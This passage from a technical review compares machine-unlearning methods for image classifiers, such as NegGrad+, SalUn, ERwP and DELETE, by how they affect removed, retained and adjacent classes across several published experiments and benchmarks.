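Of these versions, only UNSIR brought the probe below the retrained reference in all six settings that Gao and colleagues tried. With twenty Tiny-ImageNet classes removed, the probe still recognised them 53.8% of the time after NegGrad+, compared with 30.4% for the reference. These results are more mixed than Gao and colleagues' claim that the versions consistently beat the reference at removing information from the features, with only a very mild loss of retained accuracy.

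The effect on the retained classes depends on the dataset. Relative to the original model, the five versions ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 2.2 on CIFAR-10, and from no change to a loss of 2.8 on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, all five lost between 2.7 and 4.5 points.

UNSIR gives the most useful comparison because its ordinary version left the removed class's features mostly intact. On CIFAR-10, the class-mean version cut the probe's accuracy on the removed class from 85% to 31% without further reducing accuracy on the retained classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, it cut the probe's accuracy from 61% to 27%, but retained accuracy was almost four points lower than with ordinary UNSIR. A new final layer recovered only 0.15 points of that loss, so the damage here was in the features. There is no control that trains a class-mean classifier without unlearning, so some of the loss might come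 from the classifier or the extra training.

Removing the class from the output is also harder when unlearning cannot rely on changing only the final layer. With the class-mean classifier, the model still labelled 80.7% of the removed CIFAR-10 images correctly after random-label unlearning, and 12.9% after UNSIR. The user could then reduce accuracy on the class to zero by deleting its weight vector.

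A larger cost appeared when Gao and colleagues used a ViT-S/16, a vision transformer that had already learned from ImageNet. They removed twenty Tiny-ImageNet classes with both versions of NegGrad+. These are the linear probe's accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Retained classes | Removed classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| Retrained reference | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 84.7 | 67.5 |
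| NegGrad+, class-mean | 69.7 | 34.0 |

Ordinary NegGrad+ made the removed classes much harder to recognise with almost no effect on the retained ones, so a class's features can be damaged with little harm to its neighbours. The class-mean version halved the remaining accuracy on the removed classes, but it also lowered accuracy on the retained classes by 15 points. Its runs on this dataset used learning rates of up to 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for the ordinary version, so the extra damage may be partly due to the higher learning rates. The retrained reference is also unusual here, because it started from the same ImageNet features and had probably already been trained on many of the removed objects.

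### Choosing which weights to change

SalUn tries to limit the damage by updating only the weights with the largest gradients for the removed class, usually half of them. This set of marked weights is called a saliency mask. Random-label training then changes only the marked weights:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η mᵢ ∂L/∂θᵢ

where mᵢ is 1 for a marked weight and 0 for any other. The loss L is the random-label objective, including its term for the retained images.

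Habbati and colleagues tested whether the choice of weights matters. They unlearned ten CIFAR-10 classes and ten CIFAR-100 classes, one at a time, with three random seeds each. For each class and seed, they ran the same random-label training with SalUn's mask, a random mask of the same size, and no mask. Forget accuracy fell to zero on CIFAR-10 under all three. Prototype accuracy on the removed class was 93.2% with SalUn's mask, 93.9% with the random mask, and 93.6% with no mask. Choosing weights by Fisher importance gave 93.4%.

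Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, so they also tested for equivalence. Before the experiment, they set a margin of five percentage points, a little more than the variation between seeds. The differences on CIFAR-10 were reliably smaller than this, as were the linear probe's differences on CIFAR-100. Prototype accuracy on CIFAR-100 varied too much between classes to settle most of the comparisons.

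Habbati and colleagues explain the result by where the gradient is concentrated. The last two of the network's four blocks and the final layer contain about 92% of the squared gradient for the removed class on CIFAR-10 and about 81% on CIFAR-100. Most masks therefore act on the same late layers. The gradient for the retained data is distributed similarly, with about 95% and 79% in these layers, so removing one class and preserving the others both involve mainly the same part of the network.

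The size of the last block and the final layer may explain much of this. They contain 75% of the network's weights, so even a random mask would select about three quarters of its weights from them. On CIFAR-10, they account for about 83% of the squared gradient, which is only slightly more than their share of the weights.

They then tried the opposite placement. They froze the last block and the final layer and trained only the earlier layers, which hold a quarter of the weights. The results, in percent, are for the removed class:

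| Layers changed | Forget accuracy | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-100 | Prototype, CIFAR-10 | Prototype, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn's selection | 0 | 98.0 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Early layers only | 0–4 | 96.8 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 59.0 |
| Retrained reference | 0 | 91.8 | 87.4 | 41.5 | 25.4 |

The model's forget accuracy fell to zero even though its final layer hadn't changed. The early layers must have shifted the removed class's features enough for the old final-layer weights to misclassify them, but a new final layer could still identify the class. Changing the features therefore doesn't necessarily remove the information they contain about the class. Nor did changing the early layers necessarily harm the retained classes. Their accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 72–74%, about the same as for the retrained reference, and it dropped by three to six points only when the learning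 rate was tripled.

Relying on a single measure can be misleading. On CIFAR-100, SalUn matched the retrained reference almost exactly in the prototype column, but the linear probe still recognised the forgotten class five points more often than it did in the reference. Late-layer updates had spread out or shifted the cluster without making the class inseparable from the others.

These experiments compare placements using only random-label unlearning on one network. They don't show that a saliency mask is useless with other objectives, or that it never protects the retained classes.

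### Features at ImageNet scale

A larger experiment gives much stronger evidence of damage to the features. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed 100 randomly chosen classes from a ResNet-50 trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K. To test the features without the final layer, they used images from other collections, including Office-Home, which shows everyday objects, and CUB, which contains 200 species of birds. They stored the features of 80% of these images and labelled each remaining image by a vote among its five nearest neighbours in the stored set.

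Four of the methods used only images of the removed classes. One of them, pseudo-labelling, resembles random-label unlearning, but gives each removed image the retained class that the original model considers most likely. DUCK, which also trains on retained data, moves each removed image's features towards the nearest wrong class average. The figures are accuracies on test images, in percent:

| Method | Uses retained data | Retained classes | Removed classes | Office-Home neighbours | CUB neighbours |
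|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 76.5 | 76.1 | 80.3 | 43.4 |
| Retrained reference | – | 75.6 | 0.0 | 77.3 | 36.9 |
| Gradient ascent | No | 11.3 | 1.5 | 29.7 | 10.4 |
| Random labels | No | 13.0 | 5.5 | 44.0 | 8.0 |
| SalUn | No | 19.1 | 9.3 | 38.5 | 8.0 |
| Pseudo-labels | No | 76.9 | 1.0 | 80.3 | 43.3 |
| DUCK | Yes | 74.5 | 0.9 | 79.8 | 39.0 |
| SCRUB | Yes | 65.7 | 1.1 | 74.7 | 42.2 |

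Gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn destroyed most of the features' usefulness. The neighbour test doesn't use the final layer, so that layer can't have caused the drop on Office-Home and CUB. The same three methods also cut accuracy on the retained classes from about 81% to less than 8% on two newer networks, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T.

Kim and colleagues suggest that ascent collapses because its loss has no upper limit, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the random-label loss has a lower limit and the features collapsed anyway. The absence of retained data must matter, since random labels caused a drop of only a point or two in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which included retained data.

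But pseudo-labelling also used no retained data and lost nothing. Apart from training settings, which Kim and colleagues tuned separately for each method, it differs from random-label unlearning only in its choice of wrong labels. Random labels such as "truck" for a dog change shared features much more than a pseudo-label such as "cat" does, and without retained images nothing counteracts that change.

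Pseudo-labelling spared the features mainly by barely changing them, with neighbour accuracies within 0.1 points of the original model's. Like Gao and colleagues, Kim and colleagues also compared updating the full model with updating only the final layer. For most methods, the two produced similar features and output scores. In CKA comparisons on ImageNet, every method's features were closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's. With random classes, this test isn't very demanding, because the original and retrained models had a similarity of 0.88.

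Training on retained data doesn't guarantee that the features survive. In Yong and colleagues' experiments, a CIFAR-10 model unlearned with UNSIR kept only 27.6% accuracy on the retained images. Its features for those images had a CKA similarity of 0.04 to those of retrained models, whose features had a similarity of 0.93 to one another. Gao and colleagues used the same method, dataset and type of network and kept 91.8% accuracy. Different settings probably explain the gap. Gao and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 0.00005, while the original UNSIR experiments used 0.02 for the damaging step.

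To make the test harder, Kim and colleagues removed the 100 ImageNet classes whose features were most similar to those of the CUB birds. With no closely related classes left to maintain the bird features, the retrained model's neighbour accuracy on CUB fell to 23.9%. Pseudo-labelling left it at 37.3%, well above the retrained model. Contrastive unlearning, which acts directly on the features to separate removed images from retained ones, lowered it to 13.7%, but also reduced accuracy on the retained ImageNet classes to 46.2%, against 74.3% for the retrained model. When 200 such classes were removed, contrastive unlearning kept accuracy on the retained classes at 73.5%, less than a point below the retrained model. For each number of classes, Kim and colleagues reused the settings from the random removals, so unsuitable settings may explain much of the loss in the 100-class test.

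## What the retained classes lose on average

In class unlearning, the retained classes can lose almost none or almost all of their accuracy, even when training includes images of those classes. In 2022, Singh and colleagues reported both outcomes for the same network and data. Adding loss maximisation to ordinary training on the retained classes cut accuracy on them from 69.8% to 6.5%. With one more term in the loss, accuracy was 69.3%.

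### Removing twenty classes with little data

Singh and colleagues wanted to remove classes when most of the training data is no longer available. This can happen when a model learns its classes in stages and its owner keeps only a few images from earlier stages, or when several organisations train a model together and one of them later has to remove a class without the others' help. In their main test, they removed 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes using only 10% of the training images, or 50 per class. This gave them 1,000 images of the removed classes and 4,000 of the retained ones.

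Their method, Efficient Removal with Preservation (ERwP), first selects the weights that matter most to the removed classes:

1. Convert the images of one removed class to greyscale, average the network's predictions for them and compute the gradient of the loss. The network never saw grey images in training, so the weights relevant to the class should receive large gradients.
2. In each layer, rank the weights by the size of their gradients and temporarily set the top 20% to zero.
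3. If the network still recognises the class, double the number of weights. If it doesn't, try a smaller number and keep that if accuracy on the class stays low.
4. Restore the weights, repeat the process for the other removed classes and combine the selections.

Singh and colleagues found that deleting the selected weights severely harmed the retained classes, which also use them. ERwP therefore retrains these weights and leaves the others unchanged. For a batch of S images, it minimises

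(1/S) · (Σ loss on retained images − Σ loss on removed images) + β · L(distillation)

The first part trains the model normally on the retained classes while maximising its loss on the removed ones. The distillation term keeps the new model close to the original, but only in its scores for the retained classes. It converts both models' scores for those classes to probabilities and penalises any difference.

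The penalty term also applies to images of the removed classes. The dog photograph from the three-feature example scored 1.0 for cat and −0.8 for truck. ERwP divides these scores by 2 before converting them to probabilities, which gives 0.71 for cat and 0.29 for truck. Lowering the dog score by any amount leaves these probabilities unchanged, but the penalty grows if the update also changes the gap between the cat and truck scores.

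### What the ablation shows

To see what each term does, Singh and colleagues added them one at a time on a ResNet-56. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Training loss | Removed, output | Removed, prototype | Retained, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.8 | 68.7 | 69.9 |
| Retained images only | 66.5 | 68.2 | 69.8 |
| With loss maximisation added | 0.0 | 24.4 | 6.5 |
| With distillation added as well | 0.0 | 47.8 | 69.3 |
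| Retrained reference | 0.0 | 45.4 | – |

Loss maximisation lowered prototype accuracy on the removed classes to 21 points below the retrained reference. The reference learned all its features from the retained classes, so the update seems to have destroyed features that the retained classes need, which would explain why their accuracy collapsed too.

That explanation is probably incomplete. The ablation has no prototype or probe result for the retained classes, and 24.4% is far above the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes. Because the update targeted the removed classes, the features probably identify the retained classes at least as well, which would be much better than the final layer's 6.5%. This is consistent with another of the paper's experiments, in which a network trained from scratch on only the 4,000 retained images labelled 30.2% of the retained test images correctly,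 even though its prototype accuracy on the removed classes was only 20.2%. The features were probably damaged, but much of the collapse may have been in the final layer.

Distillation restored accuracy on the retained classes, but it also raised prototype accuracy on the removed classes by 23 points. As with the bad-teacher method, copying the original model's outputs probably preserved some of the information that identifies the removed classes.

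The experiment doesn't show that loss maximisation usually causes a collapse. Each image counts equally, so the removed images have a fifth of the total weight if the batches reflect the data. This corresponds to NegGrad+ with w = 0.8, the lowest value Mirlach and colleagues tried. The retained term also covers only 50 images per class, and a network can keep labelling those correctly while getting worse at new ones.

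Singh and colleagues ran the version without distillation as an ablation of ERwP, and they don't report tuning its learning rate, weighting or stopping point separately. They ran it on one network and one set of removed classes, and none of their nine baselines uses loss maximisation. With the full training data, ERwP matched the original model's retained accuracy after only two or three epochs, but they didn't repeat the ablation on that data, so it is unclear how much the shortage of images contributed to the collapse.

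It is also unclear how strong the distillation must be. On a ResNet-20, accuracy on the retained classes stayed between 66.0% and 66.8% for values of β from 8 to 12, but the paper gives no results for values between 0 and 8.

### The cost of the full method

ERwP appears almost harmless when compared with the original model. A fairer comparison is with a model whose weight vectors for the removed classes have simply been deleted, because it too has fewer classes to choose from. These are retained accuracies in percent, including a test on CUB, the collection of 200 bird species, with 20 species removed:

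| Dataset and network | Original | Weight vectors deleted | ERwP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 67.1 | 69.9 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 69.9 | 72.4 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 75.7 |
| CUB, ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 75.5 |

On CIFAR-100, ERwP's average accuracy on the retained classes was less than a point below the original model's, but about three points below deletion's. In exchange, ERwP made the removed classes harder to recognise from the features, which deletion cannot do.

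Baseline methods can reduce retained accuracy much more, even without maximising any loss. When Singh and colleagues trained the original ResNet-56 again for its full schedule, using only the 4,000 retained images, it stopped predicting the removed classes, but its retained accuracy fell to 57.8%. A few epochs of gentle fine-tuning on the same images kept retained accuracy at 70.1%, but the model still recognised 66.9% of the images from the removed classes. When ERwP removed 100 ImageNet classes using 5% of the data, retained accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points on three networks.

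### Twenty-three methods with their published settings

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 unlearning methods in one framework, using the settings from each method's original paper. Its whole-class test removed the first class of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18, and the first class of a 50-class version of Tiny-ImageNet from a MobileViT, a small vision transformer.

The table includes two methods from a 2023 unlearning competition. Masked Small Gradients resets the weights with the smallest gradients, and Convolution Transpose swaps the rows and columns of the network's convolutional filters. Both then train on the retained data. The "removed" and "retained" columns are for training images, and all figures are in percent:

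| Method | CIFAR-10, removed | CIFAR-10, retained | CIFAR-10, test | Tiny-ImageNet, removed | Tiny-ImageNet, retained | Tiny-ImageNet, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 59.9 |
| Retrained reference | 0.0 | 100.0 | 84.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 57.5 |
| SSD | 0.0 | 100.0 | 83.8 | 0.0 | 12.7 | 8.8 |
| SalUn | 3.5 | 100.0 | 84.3 | 2.8 | 100.0 | 55.2 |
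| Bad teacher | 1.5 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 56.8 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 100.0 | 83.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 59.8 |
| UNSIR | 70.5 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 58.8 |
| Masked Small Gradients | 10.5 | 87.9 | 77.3 | 1.2 | 21.3 | 19.6 |
| Convolution Transpose | 3.4 | 68.3 | 60.9 | 65.6 | 47.6 | 43.5 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 65.1 | 57.7 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 24.6 |

The test columns include images of the removed class, so even a perfect removal lowers them, and the right comparison is the retrained reference. Its 84.2% on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 93.5% on the nine retained classes. SSD, SalUn, the bad teacher and SCRUB all removed the class and came within about 0.6 points of that.

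The same settings often failed on Tiny-ImageNet. SSD went from nearly no loss to a collapse, while SCRUB and UNSIR didn't remove the class at all. SalUn and the bad teacher still worked and kept perfect accuracy on the retained training images, but their test accuracy was 2.2 and 0.7 points below the reference, respectively. Li and colleagues changed the dataset and the network together, so it is unclear which caused the failures. They also removed only one class from each dataset, so other classes might give different results.

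In this version, the amnesiac method damages the retained classes because it reverses the stored weight updates from every training batch that contained an image to be removed. Nearly every batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images contains at least one image of any given class, so reversing those updates undoes most of what the model learned about all ten classes. Later training on retained data only partly repairs the damage.

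### Eighteen methods after tuning

In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) instead gave each of 18 methods 300 attempts to find good settings. They tested the methods on five image datasets with a ResNet-18, and on four of these with a TinyViT, a small transformer. The task was to unlearn a random 10% of the training images, so the results apply only indirectly to whole classes.

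For CIFAR-100, the accuracies in percent were:

| Method | ResNet-18, retained | ResNet-18, test | TinyViT, retained | TinyViT, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98 | 56 | 87 | 61 |
| Retrained reference | 100 | 55 | 100 | 60 |
| Gradient ascent | 34 | 24 | 60 | 46 |
| NegGrad+ | 89 | 49 | 84 | 55 |
| Random labels | 100 | 52 | 98 | 57 |
| SalUn | 98 | 51 | 97 | 57 |
| SCRUB | 97 | 53 | 77 | 57 |
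| Bad teacher | 98 | 54 | 82 | 57 |
| Training on retained data only | 98 | 54 | 100 | 55 |

Every method in the table except gradient ascent lost between one and six points of test accuracy compared with the retrained reference. NegGrad+ lost five points more than training on retained data alone on the ResNet-18, but the same amount on the TinyViT.

Cadet and colleagues grouped the methods by how closely their accuracies matched the retrained model's in each of nine combinations of dataset and network. Training on retained data alone and Masked Small Gradients were in the best group eight times, SalUn six times, and NegGrad+ and random labels five times. Gradient ascent was never in the best group, was in the worst group seven times, and once failed to produce a full set of usable models. A method that adds noise according to Fisher information failed in all nine.

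The gradient ascent result might seem to show that even careful tuning cannot prevent a collapse, but the tuning had another aim as well. Cadet and colleagues looked for the settings with the lowest value of

⅓ · (gap on retained images + gap on removed images + gap on validation images) + D

Each gap is the difference in accuracy from the retrained model. D measures the success of a membership attack, from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect attack. Lower scores are better. When calculated from test results instead of validation results, the score is about 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 for the collapsed ResNet-18 and 0.15 + 0.47 = 0.62 for the unchanged original model. The collapse therefore counts as an improvement, because the loss of accuracy is smaller than the gain in resistance to the attack. A search that gave more weight to retained accuracy might have chosen a gentler run of ascent, but that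 run would have removed less.

### The same methods with and without tuning

The two benchmarks can be compared because Li and colleagues also tested the removal of random images from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They removed 2% of the images, whereas Cadet and colleagues removed 10%. The figures are percentage points of test accuracy lost compared with each benchmark's own retrained model:

| Method | Published settings | After 300 tuning attempts |
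|---|---|---|
| Convolution Transpose | 27.4 | 6 |
| Masked Small Gradients | 8.7 | 4 |
| SalUn | 0.3 | 3 |
| Bad teacher | 0.5 | 3 |

Convolution Transpose lost far less accuracy after tuning, even though it had to remove five times as much data, so tuning probably explains most of its improvement. But the last two methods lost more accuracy after tuning. This may be partly because they had to remove more data, and partly because the tuning formula gives higher scores to settings that give up some accuracy to resist the membership attack.

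The tuning also relied on a retrained model as the target, which the owner of a real model wouldn't have. Dolgova and Stich chose settings without one. They considered only runs that kept more than 90% accuracy on all retained training images and more than 70% on the retained images of the affected class, and chose the one with the lowest accuracy on the removed images. If no run qualified, they took the one with the highest overall retained accuracy. This rule is sensible for someone who needs a usable model, but it makes a collapse unlikely to appear in the results. A loss of one or two points under such a rule therefore shows what a method can achieve but gives little evidence of how often it fails.

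By contrast, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues reported every configuration they tried. For combined ascent and descent, they tried 48, covering four learning rates, three training lengths, two ascent lengths and two batch sizes. The full set of results is a better guide to the risk for someone who has to choose settings without knowing in advance which will work.

### How sensitive the results are to settings

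Accuracy on the retained classes can depend heavily on a single setting. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) removes whole classes using a loss function in which a weight, β, trades retained accuracy against resistance to membership attacks. Retained accuracy was almost the same at β = 0, 5 and 10 (94.28% at β = 10), but fell to 77.67% at β = 20.

The learning rate can reverse how unlearning methods rank. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared methods on models that process both images and text. One of them, KL Min, combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on retained data. At a learning rate of 0.00001, KL Min had almost no effect and RMU clearly performed better. At 0.00005, KL Min beat RMU by a wide margin. Testing every method at only one of these rates would have led to the wrong conclusion about one of them.

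However, a better learning rate does not always solve the problem. In *Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting* (2025), higher rates generally reduced accuracy on removed, retained and test images alike. *SALMUBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing sensitive associations from multimodal models, tested loss maximisation over a wide range of rates. Whenever loss maximisation reached the forgetting target, the model's general knowledge fell well below the level it was meant to keep. Similarly, in the linear model with fixed features, changing the learning rate doesn't make ascent more selective.

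A search can also avoid the damage by giving the ascent term a weight of 0. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) tuned GradDiff, the language-model counterpart of NegGrad+, on a benchmark for removing facts about invented authors. When 5% of the data was to be removed, the search gave the retained term a weight of 1 and the ascent term a weight of 0, so the result reported for GradDiff involved no ascent. When 10% was to be removed, the weights were 0.8 and 0.2.

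In other recipes, ascent is only a small part of the training. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) used two epochs of ascent on CIFAR-100 at a learning rate of 0.001, then trained on the retained data at rates up to 0.1. Retained accuracy after such a run mostly reflects how well the second stage repaired the damage rather than how much damage the ascent did.

### Why both a collapse and a small loss are possible

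These experiments differ in several ways, so we can only infer why their results differ. One likely cause is the strength of the ascent. In the earlier calculation, where two images pull a weight in opposite directions, the pulls cancel at a retained error of 0.25 when w = 0.8, but at 0.01 when w = 0.99. Singh and colleagues' version without distillation therefore allowed much more damage before the retained term offset the ascent.

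The amount of retained data probably matters just as much. In Tarun and colleagues' tests, UNSIR harmed the retained classes far more with 50 images per class than with 3,000. Singh and colleagues also had 50 images per class, but their results with retained images alone show that so little data is harmless if the weights hardly move. The harm seems to occur when a method pushes the model strongly away from the removed classes and has too few retained images to preserve performance on the others.

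Runs also differ in length, and some limit the size of each step. Gao and colleagues ran NegGrad+ on a vision transformer for only three epochs and clipped the gradients, which limits how far a single batch can move the weights. Across their networks and datasets, the retained classes usually lost between one and seven points with this method. A longer run without clipping could have done more harm.

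A direct test would repeat Singh and colleagues' ablation with more retained images, several values of w and several stopping points, changing one of these at a time. It would also need to report each retained class separately, because the average loss can be small even when one class has a large loss.

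## Retained classes that resemble the removed one

If an update spreads through shared features, the retained classes most like the removed one should lose the most accuracy. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) reports a similar pattern after removing one class from CIFAR-10 models. It ranks the retained test images by how close their features are to the removed class's average features, then measures accuracy on the closest 2%, 5% and 10%. Several methods kept high retained accuracy overall but lost noticeably more accuracy on these images.

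That doesn't prove that the resemblance caused the harm. A cat photograph whose features lie close to the average dog's also tends to lie near the boundary between cats and dogs, so the model was probably less sure of it before unlearning. Almost any disturbance, including a few epochs of careless training, might cause the model to misclassify that photograph first. An experiment to separate the two explanations has to vary the resemblance and hold everything else fixed.

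### A score for entanglement

An early attempt to vary it came from Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*. They defined an entanglement score, computed from the original model's features:

ES = (V(removed) + V(retained)) / (½ · (‖μ(removed) − μ‖² + ‖μ(retained) − μ‖²))

V is the average squared distance between a group's features and that group's average. μ(removed) and μ(retained) are the two group averages, and μ is the average of all the data. The score is high when the features within each group are spread out and the two group averages are close together.

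A model with one feature might give two retained images the values −1 and 1, and two removed images the values 4 and 6. Each group then has V = 1, and each group average lies 2.5 from the overall average, so the score is 2/6.25 = 0.32. If the removed images had the values 0 and 2 instead, each group average would lie only 0.5 from the overall average, and the score would be 2/0.25 = 8.

The formula doesn't give a way to find data with a chosen score, so Zhao and colleagues instead ranked all training images by the distance of their features from the overall average. The 3,000 farthest images became the low-entanglement set, and sets of 3,000 from further down the ranking became the medium and high ones. On CIFAR-10, the low, medium and high sets had average scores of 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

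They then unlearned each set and compared the result with a model retrained without it. For the removed, retained and test images in turn, they subtracted the accuracy gap between the two models from 1, then multiplied the three results. A perfect match scores 1. These are the scores for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, unchanged | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 |
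| Training on retained data only | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 |
| SCRUB | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.920 |
| NegGrad | 0.929 | 0.887 | 0.766 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.800 |
| SalUn | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 |
| Random labels | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 |

Every method did worse on the high set than on the low set, and the random-label method's performance dropped the most. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training a model to put a removed image in a wrong class also makes it put nearby retained images in that class.

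The first row is a problem for that reading, because the original model's score also falls even though it had not unlearned anything. The retrained model labelled 95.1% of the low set correctly but only 77.3% of the high set, so an unchanged model starts further from the target on the high set. The high set also contained more memorised images, which the model labels correctly mainly because it trained on them. On a scale where 1 means the answer depends entirely on having seen the image, the average was 0.08 in the low set and 0.39 in the high set.

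The fall on CIFAR-10 does not come mainly from the retained images either. After NegGrad+ on the high set, the model labelled 99.97% of them correctly. With SalUn, retained accuracy was higher on the high set (99.97%) than on the low one (91.4%). SalUn's combined score was poor because the model recognised only 40.7% of the removed images, far fewer than the retrained model did. The CIFAR-100 results fit the suggested mechanism better. Retained accuracy fell between the low and medium sets, from 86.0% to 76.8% with random labels and from 99.95% to 91.4% with SalUn.

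These sets are also very unlike classes. In a fully collapsed network, where all images of a class have the same features, removing any one class gives an entanglement score of about 2. A real class would score higher because its images' features differ, but even the low set scored 310. This is presumably because it mixed images from many classes, which put their average near the centre. The score also treats all the retained data as one group, so it can't show that the removed class has one very close neighbour.

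### Aquarium fish and the other fish

In *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) look for harm in the retained data that are closely related to the removed data. They call these data adjacent and the rest remote. Their main experiment used a ResNet-18 that sorts CIFAR-100 images into 20 families of five classes each. They removed aquarium fish from the family "fish", so the other four kinds of fish were the adjacent data and the remaining 95 classes were the remote data.

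The table gives the percentage of images that each model assigned to the right family. The removed images are training images, and the others are test images. DELETE is a distillation method designed for removing classes, and GDR adjusts the gradients when forgetting and retention conflict:

| Method | Removed | Adjacent | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained reference | 38.4 | 83.9 | 83.4 |
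| Training on retained data only | 76.7 | 77.8 | 83.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 70.5 | 59.0 | 80.6 |
| SSD | 37.4 | 39.3 | 67.2 |
| SCRUB | 4.5 | 54.8 | 75.4 |
| SalUn | 3.2 | 34.9 | 71.8 |
| GDR | 4.9 | 22.3 | 79.9 |
| DELETE | 0.0 | 2.8 | 82.1 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 0.0 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

DELETE lowered accuracy by about three points on the remote classes and by 77 points on the other fish. The average loss over all 99 retained classes was only about six points. Gradient ascent left similar accuracy on the training images of the removed fish (70.5%) and the other fish (72.8%), much as it had on the two halves of the couches.

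But the adjacent fish and the removed ones share a correct answer, "fish", as well as features. A method can lower the fish score for aquarium fish by rotating the "fish" weight vector in the final layer, which would reduce accuracy on sharks and trout even if no feature changed. DELETE seems to have removed the answer "fish" almost entirely. The experiment is therefore closer to removing part of a class, such as half the couches, than to removing dogs from a model that has a separate answer for cats.

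Part of the damage in the table also comes from forgetting more than retraining would. The retrained reference still classified 38.4% of the aquarium fish as "fish", because it had learned about fish from the other four kinds, and it did slightly better on those four than the original model. Cheng and colleagues deliberately aim for zero instead.

Unlearning doesn't always cause heavy damage to retained classes that share a label with the removed one. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ViT-B, a larger vision transformer, SCRUB reduced test accuracy on the aquarium fish to 3.0%, while accuracy on the other fish fell only from 91.8% to 89.6%. Gradient ascent on the same network reduced accuracy on the other fish to 15.2%.

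### Forgetting first, then repairing the neighbours

Cheng and colleagues' own method works in two stages. The first maximises the loss on the removed images under the condition that the loss on the remote images stays at its original value, L₀. It minimises

−L(removed) + λ · (L(remote) − L₀) + (m/2) · (L(remote) − L₀)²

where m is fixed at 10 and λ starts at zero. After each step, λ increases by m times the current excess, L(remote) − L₀. If the remote loss is 0.02 too high, for example, λ grows by 0.2, and it keeps growing until the remote loss comes down. NegGrad+ needs someone to choose the balance between the two aims in advance, whereas here the balance adjusts itself. The method also stops counting any loss on a removed image above 10, so the loss has the ceiling that plain ascent lacks.

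The first stage leaves the adjacent images out because their gradients conflict with those of the removed images. This stage alone seems to have reduced accuracy on the adjacent training images to 0.1%, while accuracy on the remote ones was 100%. (The table that gives these figures appears to have its two row labels swapped, since the text describes the rows the other way round.) When the condition also covered the adjacent images, the model kept 98.3% accuracy on those it trained on and 72.8% on new ones, but still recognised 7.1% of the removed images. Protecting the adjacent images therefore achieved much of what the full method does.

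The second stage repairs the adjacent classes. It computes the gradient of the adjacent loss and subtracts the part that lies in the space spanned by the gradients of the removed and remote losses. A small step along the remaining gradient lowers the adjacent loss but leaves the other two almost unchanged.

When this projection was used alone, the model began to recognise aquarium fish again. The projection fixes only the average loss on the removed images, so the individual losses can still change. Suppose two removed images each have a loss of 5. As the model relearns the other fish, the loss on the removed image that looks most like them may drop to 0.1. If the loss on the second image rises to 9.9, the average is still 5, but the model recognises one of the two images again. In the experiment, accuracy on the removed training images rose to 18.9% while the average loss stayed steady.

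Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in how the losses are distributed. They sort the losses on the removed images after the first stage, a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ …, do the same with the current losses, b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ …, and compute the Wasserstein-2 distance:

W = √(average of (aᵢ − bᵢ)²)

In the example with two images, W is 4.9, although the average hasn't changed. The second stage now uses the gradient of ½ L(removed) + ½ W² instead of the gradient of L(removed) alone.

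This also limits how many removed images can be classified correctly again. With 20 possible answers, the correct one can only rank first if its probability is at least 1/20, which means a loss of at most log 20, or about 3. An image that starts at a loss of 10 would therefore need its loss to fall by about 7. If every removed image starts with a loss of at least 10 and the second stage holds its combined quantity exactly fixed, the paper's bound on accuracy for the removed images is about 2%. With a starting loss of 5, the bound weakens to 25%.

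With the penalty, the final model recognised none of the removed training images and 2.3% of the removed test images. It labelled 78.2% of the adjacent and 81.1% of the remote test images correctly, losses of 1.8 and 4.2 points. The whole procedure took 14 minutes, compared with 70 for retraining.

Without the penalty, accuracy on the adjacent test images reached 87.0%, almost nine points higher than with it. When Cheng and colleagues removed bees from the insect family, the penalty again lowered accuracy on the adjacent classes, this time by about six points. Some of what the model could learn about the other fish evidently also helped it recognise aquarium fish, so suppressing its recognition of aquarium fish limited what it could learn about the others. Whether the recovery in accuracy on the removed fish counts as a failure depends on the goal, since 18.9% is about half the retrained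 model's 38.4%.

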